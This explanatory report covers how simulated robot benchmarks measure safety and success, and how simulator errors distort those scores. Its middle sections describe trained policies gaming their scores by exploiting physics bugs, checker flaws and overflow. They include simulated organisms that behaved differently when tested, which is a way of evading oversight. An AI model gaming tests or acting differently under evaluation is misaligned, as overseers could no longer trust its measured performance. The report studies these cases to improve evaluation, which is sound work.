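*SAFEVLA-BENCH* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores episodes from two existing MuJoCo benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, without changing the tasks. It tests 24 policies of the same general type as GR00T. An episode counts as unsafe if it breaks any limit that applies to the task. For example, the tilt limit doesn't apply if the robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

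The table shows how often the policies broke the main limits, as a share of all episodes to which each limit applied, including failures.

| Limit | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| No contact force above 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| No force above 200 N between arm and furniture | Not available | 35.6% |
| No bystander object moved by more than 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| No carried object tilted by more than 15 degrees | 13.4% | 46.9% |
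| No contact between parts of the arm | 1.9% | 3.6% |

A bystander object is one that the robot has no reason to move. Other limits apply to the torque in the robot's joints, the force between a carried object and furniture, and objects slipping in the gripper. No policy exceeded the torque limit.

Many successful episodes were unsafe. In RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful episodes broke at least one limit. The 15 LIBERO policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18% to 28% of their episodes. The most successful policy in RoboCasa-365 had a success rate of 82% but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

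Fan and colleagues chose the limits before looking at the policies' results. The 200-newton limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, which limits how hard a robot may press on parts of a person's body. Their benchmark applies it to cabinets, pans and glasses. It is more than 13 times the load that destroys a wineglass in OopsieVerse, so a force that breaks the glass there could still pass in their benchmark.

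The forces come from MuJoCo's mj_contactForce function. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that MuJoCo smooths out short impacts and that the computed peaks are partly artifacts of the engine. The stored records also contain only one value every 50 milliseconds. If each value is a single reading rather than the highest force since the last one, the record would include a 5-millisecond impact only about one time in ten.

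### Penalizing stress inside tofu

A simulator that models a soft object's interior can penalize stress directly. In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained policies to pick up and push simulated tofu, which they modelled with the material point method in Genesis. For each particle, they computed the von Mises stress, which combines the stresses in all directions into one number. They then subtracted a penalty proportional to

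(0.8·σ_top + 0.2·σ_mean)²,

where σ_mean is the average stress over all particles and σ_top is the median of the highest 10%. The average alone could miss a hard pinch at one corner, while the single highest value fluctuated too much for training. Because of the square, halving the stress cuts the penalty to a quarter.

With the penalty and no other help, the policy never picked up the tofu, since avoiding it causes no stress. Ikemura and colleagues therefore added 20 human demonstrations per task, and in some versions the policy also practised on a rigid object first. The table shows the effect of the penalty with the other training methods unchanged.

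| Task and training | Success without → with penalty | Peak stress without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, demonstrations | 95% → 97% | 23.9 → 17.8 kPa |
| Pick up, demonstrations and rigid practice | 98% → 98% | 24.7 → 16.9 kPa |
| Push, demonstrations | 83% → 83% | 5.6 → 4.9 kPa |
| Push, demonstrations and rigid practice | 84% → 88% | 6.0 → 6.6 kPa |

For picking up, the penalty reduced peak stress by about 26% and 32%. For pushing, it made little difference, and in one case stress was slightly higher with it. The paper's headline reduction of 36.5% is relative to a policy that had neither the penalty nor the demonstrations, so it can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

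Ikemura and colleagues couldn't see the stress inside real tofu, so they had the real robot pick up a foam block soaked with 21 grams of water and weighed how much it squeezed out. Over ten attempts each, the plain policy lost 42% of the water, the policy with demonstrations and the penalty lost 10%, and the one that had also practised on a rigid object lost 22%. A policy that only imitated the demonstrations, without the penalty, also lost 10%, but it picked up the foam in only 4 of 10 attempts. The test didn't include a policy that learned by trial and error with demonstrations but no penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement on the real robot came from the penalty. The researchers also report that their policies left real tofu intact while others damaged it or failed, but they avoided repeating these trials to save food and give no damage rates.

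### Errors that a force limit inherits

Suppose a gripper releases a 150-gram wineglass half a millimetre above a shelf. The glass lands at 0.1 metres per second, too slowly to damage a real wineglass. With hard contact and 4-millisecond time steps, the shelf exerts about 5 newtons on the glass, including its weight, and DamageSim records no damage. With 1-millisecond steps, the force is about 16.5 newtons and the glass loses all its health. With compliant contact, the glass starts to lose health at a contact stiffness somewhere above 100,000 newtons per metre.

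DamageSim's formula makes damage depend on the timestep in a second way, because it subtracts damage in every physics step without accounting for the step's length. A coffee cup under a steady load of 160 newtons loses 10 points per step, so it lasts 40 milliseconds with 4-millisecond steps but 10 milliseconds with 1-millisecond steps. Multiplying the damage by the step length and choosing new values of Λ to match would remove this error for steady loads.

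The damage score may also be unreliable when an object is held still, because its acceleration is then almost zero and the direction of that acceleration is mostly numerical noise. For a wineglass, α is 1 and β is 0.5, so unless the code handles this case separately, the same squeeze could count fully in one step and half in the next.

SafeVLA-Bench keeps no running total, but a single incorrectly simulated force above the limit is enough for an episode to count as unsafe. Zhou and colleagues found a false contact of 412 newtons between a mug and a microwave in LIBERO, which alone would exceed the limit. Fan and colleagues found a LIBERO starting state with a force above 200 newtons in the first recorded frame, before any policy could have caused it.

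In their own sensitivity test, they scored the same episodes again with other force limits. Halving the limit has the same effect as doubling every simulated force, so the test shows how much the unsafe share would change if all the forces were wrong by the same factor.

| Force limit | Equivalent error at a limit of 200 N | Unsafe share of successes, LIBERO | Unsafe share of successes, RoboCasa-365 |
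|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | Real forces are twice the simulated ones | 37% | 71% |
| 200 N | None | 20% | 46% |
| 500 N | Real forces are 2.5 times smaller | 11% | 26% |

A fourfold error in contact stiffness can double the peak force of an impact. A claim such as "3% of episodes exceed 200 newtons" is therefore weak evidence about a real robot unless someone has measured the forces in similar contacts.

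### When a ranking of policies survives

A developer who only wants to choose the gentler of two policies might not need correct forces. If the simulator doubles every force for both policies, the gentler one should still produce lower forces than the other.

This isn't always true, even if the error is the same for every contact. Suppose that in simulation, policy A presses on a cabinet with 150 newtons in every episode, while policy B usually presses with 50 but hits it with 250 in one episode out of ten. With a limit of 200 newtons, A is never unsafe and B is unsafe in 10% of episodes. If the real forces are twice as high, A is unsafe in every episode and B is still unsafe in only 10%.

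A uniform force error does not change the ranking of two policies if one exceeds every force level no more often than the other. The error only changes the level at which the developer compares them. The developer can check this by plotting, for each policy, the share of episodes that exceed each force. If the curves cross near the limit, the ranking could be wrong.

An error can also affect one policy more than another. For example, policy C might lean on a door with a steady 180 newtons while policy D bumps it with an impulse of 0.5 newton-seconds. With hard contact and 4-millisecond steps, the bump averages 125 newtons over one step, so D looks gentler. With 2-millisecond steps, the bump rises to 250 newtons and exceeds the force limit, while the steady push stays at 180. This matters for LIBERO, where the longest stretch above the limit typically lasted only one recorded value. When Fan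 and colleagues required two consecutive values above the limit, 64% of LIBERO's force violations disappeared, compared with 30% of RoboCasa-365's.

Fan and colleagues conclude that their rankings are robust to moderate changes in the limits. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.84, but it includes many cases in which the new limit changed nothing, such as a looser torque limit that no episode had come near. For the safety ranking, halving the force limit gave a τ of only 0.55, so nearly a quarter of all pairs of policies changed order. With a limit of 500 newtons, the top policy changed in all five sets of tasks (counting a new tie as a change). Many of the policies have similar safety rates, so small shifts can reorder them. Large differences between policies should be more reliable.

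The foam test offers a little evidence that a simulated ranking can carry over to a real robot. The same three methods caused peak stresses of 12.8, 15.1 and 20.0 kilopascals when picking up a simulated cube of tofu, and squeezed 10%, 22% and 42% of the water out of the real foam. The order is the same, although three methods would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The sizes of the differences don't match, since the plain policy caused about 1.6 times as much simulated stress as the best method but squeezed out about four times as much water.

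### Measures that depend on motion

Displacement and tilt are more reliable measures than peak force because they depend on how objects move, which an engine can get right even if its forces are wrong. If the gripper holds an object firmly, the object's tilt depends almost entirely on the arm's position.

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to retrain the π0.5 policy, and its share of safe episodes rose from 85% to an average of 91%. Almost all the unsafe successes in the training data involved a bystander object that had moved too far, so the improvement depends much less on contact stiffness than a similar improvement in peak force would.

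A limit of 5 mm is strict enough for friction to matter. An object that starts to slide at 0.2 metres per second travels 6.8 mm if the friction coefficient is 0.3, which exceeds the limit, but only 4.1 mm if it is 0.5. Doubling the limit to 10 mm changed the safety ranking less than halving the force limit did, with a τ of 0.83. The simulated tilt angle may be right, but whether a tilt of 15 degrees spills anything depends on how full the cup is.

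Some benchmarks don't use force limits. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places obstacles in LIBERO scenes and counts the episodes without any collision. This count doesn't depend on the size of the force, so it treats a light brush and a hard blow alike. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks the order of events, for example whether a robot touches a clean surface after contamination or lets go of an object before it is fully inside a container.

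A motion-based measure can also fail because of its definition. SafeVLA-Bench's slip limit allows a held object to drop by 2 cm, and no policy broke it in LIBERO. However, the published formula appears to compare the object's height with its height before the lift. If so, an object could slide 10 cm down through the fingers without breaking the limit, as long as it stayed above its starting height. When Fan and colleagues tested one policy on a real SO-101 arm and judged slips from video, the object slipped or fell in 6 of 28 lifts. In four of those six, it still landed in the box, and the attempt counted as a success.

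## Policies that exploit simulator errors

Simulator errors do more harm when a policy trains on them. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, repeatedly adjusts a policy to raise its simulated score. If a false contact or an impossible shortcut raises the score, training reinforces the behaviour that produces it, just as it would a real skill.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

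Picking the policy with the highest simulated score favours policies whose scores are too high, even without any training. Suppose ten policies would each succeed in 70% of real attempts, and their simulated scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The average score is still about 70%, but the highest is expected to be 77.7%, because it belongs to the policy with the largest upward error. With 100 policies it would be 82.5%, and with 1,000 about 86%. Running more episodes doesn't reduce these errors, because they come from the simulated physics and not from chance differences between episodes.

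Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of a policy with settings θ in a world with physical parameters ξ, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. The developer doesn't know the real ξ, so the simulator draws n possible worlds and averages the scores:

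Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n)·Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ).

If J(θ) is the average over all possible worlds, the bias is

b = E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ J(θ) ≥ 0.

The first term is the highest score any policy gets in the sampled worlds, averaged over many possible samples. The second is the truly best policy's average score over all worlds. The bias can't be negative, because in every sample the winning policy scores at least as high as the truly best one, whose score is correct on average. So even errors that favour no policy in advance tend to make the winning policy's score too high.

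### Creatures that gained free energy

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), collects cases from researchers who bred simulated creatures by repeatedly copying and varying the highest-scoring ones. In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to breed swimmers in a simulator whose simple integration method became inaccurate for fast motion. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors added energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he bred jumpers, some knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air.

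Nick Cheney's simulated soft robots evolved to exploit the simulator's time step. The simulator saved computing time by using longer steps for robots made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The physics engine pushed these cells back out, and the robots used the pushes to vibrate across the floor. The researchers stopped this by adding damping at the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

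The most worrying case for a safety test is from 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved control programs to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Some programs braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store and was sometimes recorded as zero, earning a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

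In other cases, the physics is right and the score is badly chosen. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, he got tall towers that fell over. A real tower would do the same, so a better physics engine wouldn't have helped.

### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps far from the shelter, which the researchers expected to be the last new strategy.

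More than 200 million games later, the seekers began to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, hold on to it and ride it to the shelter. The game applied each player's movement force directly to its body, even when the player wasn't on the ground. A real person standing on a box can't move it this way, because their feet push back on the box. The error was in the rule for moving players, not in MuJoCo's contact solver.

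Box surfing appeared only after about 380 million games. A shorter training run might not have revealed it, so a policy that doesn't exploit a simulator is weak evidence that the simulator has no exploitable errors.

### Sliding along walls

In the Habitat simulator, a robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it. Many simulators allow this because it makes steering smoother for human players. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot in a room with cardboard obstacles, and in a 3D scan of the same room. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely.

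Some policies trained in the Habitat simulator learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, but the real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact. Habitat's scoring also rewarded sliding, because it measured each move as a straight line, even if that line passed through a wall. A route could then count as shorter than the shortest route the robot could actually take.

Kadian and colleagues then switched sliding off in the simulated test, without retraining the policies. The correlation between simulated and real success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation for a score that also rewards short routes rose from 0.603 to 0.875. These figures are probably somewhat too high for other policies, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the best correlation for these nine. *Out of the Box* (2021) also notes that the test room was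 very simple, with large boxes, an even floor and no doors.

Three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on. Their route scores in scans of other buildings fell by 42% to 47% when Kadian and colleagues switched it off. The scores of the six policies trained without sliding also fell, by 13% to 38%, so sliding raised scores even for policies that had not encountered it in training. Training with sliding seems to have increased this effect, although the six had also trained with noisy movements, which could explain part of the difference.

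### Collisions in successful runs

Some later studies, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), switched sliding off to prevent this. But sliding remains common in tests of robots that follow written directions. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) presents VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that runs these robots' policies with and without sliding and counts their collisions. The table shows the results for 1,839 episodes per policy.

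| Policy | Success with sliding | Success without sliding | Successful runs with a collision, sliding on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% |

OmniNav has the highest success rate with sliding but the third highest without it. Yet only three of the papers with standard results that Pham and colleagues surveyed state whether they allowed sliding.

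A collision here means that Habitat shortened a forward move because the full move would have taken the robot outside the area where it can stand. This isn't a measured impact, but it is a much better indicator than a common alternative, which counts only the moves in which the robot hardly advances. With sliding on, that alternative classified 78% to 88% of the episodes with a collision as collision-free, because a sliding robot keeps moving.

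Without sliding, many of these policies got stuck pushing against the same obstacle. Pham and colleagues added a program that blocks such moves and turns the robot away, without retraining the policies. It reversed 49% to 81% of the drop in success rate for the five policies they tried it on. Much of the drop therefore came from the policies' inability to get free after a collision, and it doesn't show that they had learned to exploit sliding. The researchers haven't tested the program on a real robot.

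### Robot hands and grippers

Manipulation gives policies more kinds of contact error to exploit. According to *ConCent* (2026), reinforcement learning in simulation often exploits unrealistic contacts and produces policies that fail on real robots. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) reports that policies can succeed at moving jointed objects by exploiting errors specific to one simulator, even when the simulated motion is physically implausible.

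Developers sometimes change a simulated scene in advance to keep a policy from exploiting its errors. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), a robot hand practises turning a simplified object on a fixed joint, without simulated screw threads. The researchers made the object thicker so that the policy wouldn't learn to push hard against it from below. In the simulation, the joint holds the object in place, so a hard push has few consequences, but the same push could jam or damage a real threaded part.

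A policy can also succeed in simulation despite poor contact. *One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) notes that rewarding a policy for touching an object in the right way hardly changes its performance in simulation but is critical for reliable contact and success on a real robot. Two policies with the same simulated success rate may therefore hold a mug very differently, and the success rate can't be used to tell which grip is better.

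### Exploits, accidents and wrong verdicts

When a policy succeeds in simulation in a physically impossible way, it may have learned to exploit a simulator error. But the error may also have helped by accident, or the success checker may be wrong.

| Problem | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned exploitation | Creatures that twitch to gain energy | The behaviour becomes more common as training in the faulty simulator continues |
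| Accident | A can that flies out of a basket | It also happens to scripted robots and to policies that never trained with the error |
| Wrong success checker | A gripper that stops above a bell and gets credit for ringing it | The motion is plausible, but the verdict contradicts the instruction |

If a policy has learned to exploit a simulator error, the developer has to repair the simulator and retrain the policy, but after an accident, repairing the simulator and repeating the test may be enough. The flying cans that Zhou and colleagues traced to false contacts were accidents, and they also spoiled the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations. If the checker is wrong, the developer can keep the recorded motion and only has to correct the verdict.

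### Success checkers that are wrong

Benchmark developers usually test a checker on demonstrations that complete the task as intended. The checker may be wrong when a policy stops halfway or finishes the task another way. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo for such errors.

SimAudit uses a language model to compare each task's instruction with the checker's code. The model proposes situations in which the two might conflict, builds them in the simulator and runs the unmodified checker. A second model then judges images of the scene without seeing the code. Of 568 proposed situations, 183 produced the predicted verdict. After the second model's review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained. Two people checked all 61 and agreed with every one.

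| Benchmark | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The checker tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the gripper has received the command to open. It therefore reported success while the gripper was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand. In another case, a robot put a stapler on a mat as instructed, but the checker wrongly reported failure because the stapler was turned by 5 degrees.

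Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and rescored recorded attempts by released policies. The repair lowered success rates by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points in RoboTwin and by up to 3.8 in RoboCasa365, but raised them in RoboDojo. The largest change was for the VPP policy in RoboDojo, where 9.1% of the verdicts changed, all from failure to success. The policies' ranking stayed the same in each benchmark.

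Errors can be much larger in individual tasks. In the bell task, the success rate of the policy X-VLA fell from 95% with the original checker to 20% with the corrected one, because its gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it. LingBot-VA kept all its successes. Using the original checker as a reward for reinforcement learning could train a policy to exploit this error by stopping above the bell.

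The repaired checkers still depend on the physics engine. They use the contact forces between a gripper and an object to determine whether the gripper has released it, so a false contact could still produce a wrong result. SimAudit can find only the defects that its language model proposes, so there may be more than 61.

### Defenses and their limits

Domain randomization reduces the simulation optimization bias because it's harder for one policy to benefit from errors in many worlds. Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, the bias doesn't grow as the number of sampled worlds increases. If the errors in the ten-policy example varied independently across 25 worlds, averaging would reduce their standard deviation from 5 points to 1 and the winner's expected advantage from 7.7 points to 1.5.

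One training method estimates how far a policy falls short of the best possible one for the sampled worlds, and stops when this gap is small enough. It produced policies for two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart, without any real training data. But the theory assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If the robot can slide along walls in all 25 simulated worlds, averaging over them doesn't remove that advantage.

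Testing a policy in a second engine can expose exploits that work in only one. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, used a hand-built MuJoCo model to test policies that had learned to walk inside neural networks trained to predict a robot's motion. Eighteen modified copies of a published network predicted motion in MuJoCo more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed in MuJoCo, while the original produced policies that walked, so a more accurate simulator can still be worse for training.

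Singh didn't use a real robot, and such failures can also come from differences between the robot models. A second engine can have the same error as the first. When Kadian and colleagues found that Habitat allowed sliding along walls, at least two other navigation simulators also allowed it by default, so moving the policies to one of those wouldn't have exposed the problem.

A developer can also penalize deep penetration and unexplained energy. In each physics step, the total energy of the robot and objects, including energy stored in springs and by height, should rise by no more than the work done by the motors:

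ΔE ≤ W_motors.

The penalty needs to cover whole episodes as well as single steps. If it ignores gains below 2 millijoules per step, a policy could gain 1 millijoule in each 4-millisecond step, or 2.5 joules in 10 seconds. The energy rule also wouldn't catch box surfing if it counted the force that moves a player as a motor. In engines with soft contact, a firm grip requires some overlap, so penalizing all penetration might teach the policy to hold objects too loosely.

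Penalizing an exploit or repairing the simulator may not stop training from producing another exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that put all the atoms at the same point. After physicists ruled this out, the search returned a result that violated a different physical law. In another experiment, Charles Ofria tested simulated organisms separately and removed those that multiplied faster than their parents. The population evolved to stop multiplying when it received the test's inputs, but multiplied faster outside the test. Developers should therefore keep at least one check that they use neither to train policies nor to select them.

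Policies that exploit simulator errors tend to score highest, so the highest-scoring episodes are worth watching. A researcher found this way that creatures whose jumping had seemed to improve nearly tenfold were turning somersaults. For a safety test, the developer should also inspect the episodes with the lowest forces, because the most violent landings in Feldt's simulation could appear to involve no force. But a video doesn't show that a contact force is wrong, and an exploit won't stand out among the best policies if nearly all of them benefit from it, as they did in Habitat. Comparing each route with the shortest possible one would have helped there.

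*ConCent* adjusts the shapes of simulated objects until the simulation reproduces a real demonstration, then trains the policy to follow the same sequence of contacts. This makes unrealistic contacts less useful to the policy, but also discourages better strategies that the demonstrator didn't use.

Real trials can expose errors that all simulators share, but Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours for 405 real runs, and ended any run after 40 collisions to protect the robot. Real trials can also miss rare exploits. If a policy fails dangerously in one real attempt out of 200, 50 trials have a 78% chance of missing the failure.

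### Policies trained only on real data

A policy trained only on recordings of real robots can't have learned to exploit a simulator's errors, because it never encountered them in training, but it can still benefit from them by accident. For example, if it often brushes against walls, it would score higher in a simulator that lets it slide along them, as the six navigation policies trained without sliding did.

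Many policies tested on simulated benchmarks were also trained on simulated data. For example, the versions of GR00T that Song and colleagues tested had additional training on RoboCasa365's own data.

Using simulated scores to choose between policies trained on real data reintroduces the optimization bias. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good versions of a policy while training it on real recordings, then picks the one with the best simulated score. With the same independent errors of 5 points, that score is expected to be about 9 points too high, even though no version was trained in simulation. Running that version again in the same simulator would reproduce the overestimate.

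## Validating a simulator against real robots

A simulated breakage rate of 1 glass in 100 attempts is useful only if the real robot breaks glasses about as often. Engineers in fields such as spaceflight and medical devices have long had to justify relying on simulations, and they divide this work into verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks how closely the results match the real world. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction could be, given what the developer doesn't know exactly. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B (2024), uses the related term "uncertainty characterization" for identifying and describing all the relevant sources of uncertainty.

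For the 0.3 kg mug that falls half a metre, verification would find the small error in peak force from using 4-millisecond steps. Only a measurement can show that the real tabletop is stiffer than the simulated one. If the developer knows only that the stiffness is between 100,000 and 1,000,000 newtons per metre, uncertainty quantification gives a peak force of about 540 to 1,700 newtons.

### Why validation needs a stated use

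NASA defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". A simulator can be accurate enough for one use but too inaccurate for another, even when the simulated scene is the same. The cube tosses, for example, support using some engines to predict where a hard object that hardly bounces will come to rest, but not to predict how hard it will land.

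A simulator's stated use also has to include the conditions. NASA calls the range of inputs for which a simulation agrees with reality its domain of validation. If a developer has compared simulated forces with real ones only while a robot pressed slowly on door handles, a fast collision is outside this domain. The simulator will still calculate a force for the collision, but nobody has checked whether that force is right.

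The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for medical devices, V&V 40, bases the amount of evidence a model needs on the risk of relying on it. The risk is higher if a wrong decision could do serious harm and if the decision depends mainly on the model. A simulation that only selects glasses for a real test therefore needs less evidence than one that replaces the test. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, recommends setting the evidence requirements before running any simulations.

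Following a standard doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, from ESRD, which sells simulation software, criticizes the NASA and ASME standards for requiring evidence that certain checks took place, when a decision-maker needs to know how large the errors are. The developer should therefore state the acceptable error, such as 20% in peak force, before a robot test.

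The developer also needs to keep validation separate from calibration, the process of adjusting parameters until the simulation agrees with measurements. If the developer fits friction to 50 recorded slips, a good match on those slips doesn't show how well the simulator predicts the next one.

### Replaying robot motion

The simplest comparison is to send the same commands to a real robot and a simulated one. Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018), in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, did this with a Kinova arm and tracked its wrist to within 1 mm with 24 cameras. They repeated each movement 20 times and left most simulator settings at their defaults. In the hardest task, the arm pushed a 7.5 cm plastic cube across a table. The real cube slid 9.8 cm and stayed flat.

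| Simulator | Summed error, two joints moving | Summed error, pushing the cube | Simulated cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 49.4 m | 23.5 m | Moved 11.4 cm and tipped over |
| PyBullet | 7.0 m | 20.1 m | Not touched |
| V-REP with Bullet 2.83 | 80.0 m | 25.2 m | Moved 8.7 cm and tipped over |
| V-REP with Vortex | 5.7 m | 21.1 m | Hardly moved |

The errors are sums over all time steps, so only the differences between simulators matter. PyBullet had the smallest error in the pushing task even though its gripper passed over the cube, because the score measures the arm's path. V-REP and PyBullet used versions of the same engine but gave very different results, so the settings and surrounding platform also affected the results.

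Collins and colleagues concluded that simulating arm motion was largely solved, but simulating contact between objects was not. They tested simulator versions that are now old and used default settings. The 2020 tuning study showed that tuning can reverse a ranking of simulators based on default settings.

In the newer *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also compared torques. They fitted a MuJoCo model of a two-armed G2 robot to recorded movements, then tested it on a separate 33-second recording. Depending on the joint, the typical position error was between 0.35 and 2.0 degrees, and the typical torque error was between 0.7 and 4.0 newton-metres. The largest torque error, at a shoulder joint, corresponds to a force of almost 6 newtons at a hand 0.7 m away. That is about the target force per finger when Cha and colleagues' robot lifted cardboard boxes.

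### Replaying objects in three engines

Yang and colleagues also replayed five recordings of a real robot handling an object. The simulated robot received the recorded commands, and the object moved freely. They fitted each object's parameters in MuJoCo, then reused them unchanged in Newton (with MuJoCo Warp) and PhysX. The table shows the error in the object's position before and after fitting, in millimetres or in pixels of the camera image.

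| Object | MuJoCo | Newton | PhysX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 39.6 → 25.2 mm | 41.0 → 25.1 mm | 38.7 → 26.2 mm |
| Gum box | 12.8 → 12.2 mm | 13.4 → 13.6 mm | 11.0 → 11.5 mm |
| Sponge | 35.0 → 20.8 mm | 59.9 → 21.8 mm | 25.5 → 524.6 mm |
| Shuttlecock | 19.7 → 11.2 px | 19.8 → 11.3 px | 97.4 → 97.4 px |
| Pen | 9.3 → 9.5 px | 9.2 → 9.5 px | 203.5 → 251.1 px |

Newton's results resemble MuJoCo's because both use the same contact law. In PhysX, with the fitted parameters, the robot failed to lift the sponge, and the shuttlecock and pen rolled away before the gripper closed. A validation result from one engine therefore may not hold in another, even with the same parameters.

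All three tasks succeeded with settings specific to PhysX, but not necessarily for the right physical reasons. The pen needed damping so strong that any spin would die away within a few milliseconds. The fingers sank up to 33 mm into the sponge, whose shortest side is 32 mm.

A replay can reveal little about forces. Varying the kettle's simulated mass from 0.2 to 1.6 kg changed the position error by less than 1 mm, even though the grip force needed to hold it would change eightfold. Each object also had only one real recording, so the study doesn't show how well the fitted parameters would predict another attempt.

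### Comparing whole tasks

The most direct way for developers to check whether a simulator predicts success rates is to run the same policy on the same tasks in simulation and reality. Yang and colleagues did this for 22 combinations of robot and task, with tasks such as sorting fruit, stacking blocks and folding towels. In the new experiments, they trained a version of the π0.5 policy on real data for each task. When the paper lists the number of episodes, it ranges from 30 to 100 in each environment.

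The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.9686 and differed by 0.0405 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated score was at most 0.11 too low and at most 0.08 too high. This is strong evidence that the simulator can be used to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones for these policies.

The correlation is high partly because the tasks vary widely in difficulty, with real scores ranging from 0.24 for stacking blocks to 1.00 for sorting fruit. Among the 16 combinations with a real score of at least 0.68, the correlation is only about 0.8. Because different tasks used different policies, the correlation also doesn't show whether the simulator could be used to pick the better of two policies for the same task.

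System identification slightly improved the agreement. Across the 14 combinations for which the paper reports scores before and after it, the average difference fell from 0.055 to 0.044. The difference shrank in eight combinations, grew in one and stayed the same in five. Folding cloth with the G2 robot accounted for nearly half of the total improvement.

Chance could explain an improvement of this size. If a robot succeeds in 75% of attempts, the success rates in two independent sets of 50 attempts differ by about 7 percentage points on average, even under identical conditions. Matched starting layouts and partial credit should reduce this variation, but the study doesn't report repeated evaluations that would show by how much.

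The study has other limits. The team evaluated its own platform, and people scored the real attempts while software scored the simulated ones. Eight of the 22 results came from an earlier study without system identification for that robot. Most importantly for safety, the team had no measurements of real contact forces to compare with the simulated ones.

The scores also give credit for each completed stage, so they are not success rates. If a task consists of choosing an object and lifting it, a robot that always chooses correctly but never lifts anything scores 0.5, the same as a robot that completes both stages in half of its attempts and neither in the rest.

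### Other paired studies

SimplerEnv (2024), the source of the SIMPLER tasks, matched the simulated camera images and robot control to the real ones, then compared how policies rank in simulation and on real robots. As the earlier friction test showed, an accurate ranking is weak evidence that the simulated friction is correct.

In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), Yu, Meng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control two robot arms in 16 household tasks, with three attempts per task in Isaac Sim and three in reality. It succeeded in 41.7% of the simulated attempts and 45.8% of the real ones. Ten tasks had the same number of successes in both, and the other six differed by one. These counts give a correlation of about 0.91 across tasks.

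Seven of the ten exact matches were tasks in which the robot never succeeded. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, so these matches are weak evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of trials limits statistical precision and that the results may not apply to other models.

The damage checks also differed for the tasks with jelly and a peeled orange segment. Real attempts had to show no visible crushing, while the simulated object had to suffer no structural damage. The real arms had no dedicated contact-force sensors. The robot never completed the jelly task in either environment, and in the example Yu and colleagues show, it failed to lift the jelly. The matching scores therefore don't show that the simulator predicts when jelly gets crushed.

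A faulty success checker can distort a score by more than the gap between simulation and reality. The largest correction in RoboDojo (2026), 9.1 percentage points, was more than twice the average difference between simulated and real results in the Genie Sim study. RoboDojo's consistency across graphics cards shows that its tests are repeatable, but not that they agree with a real robot.

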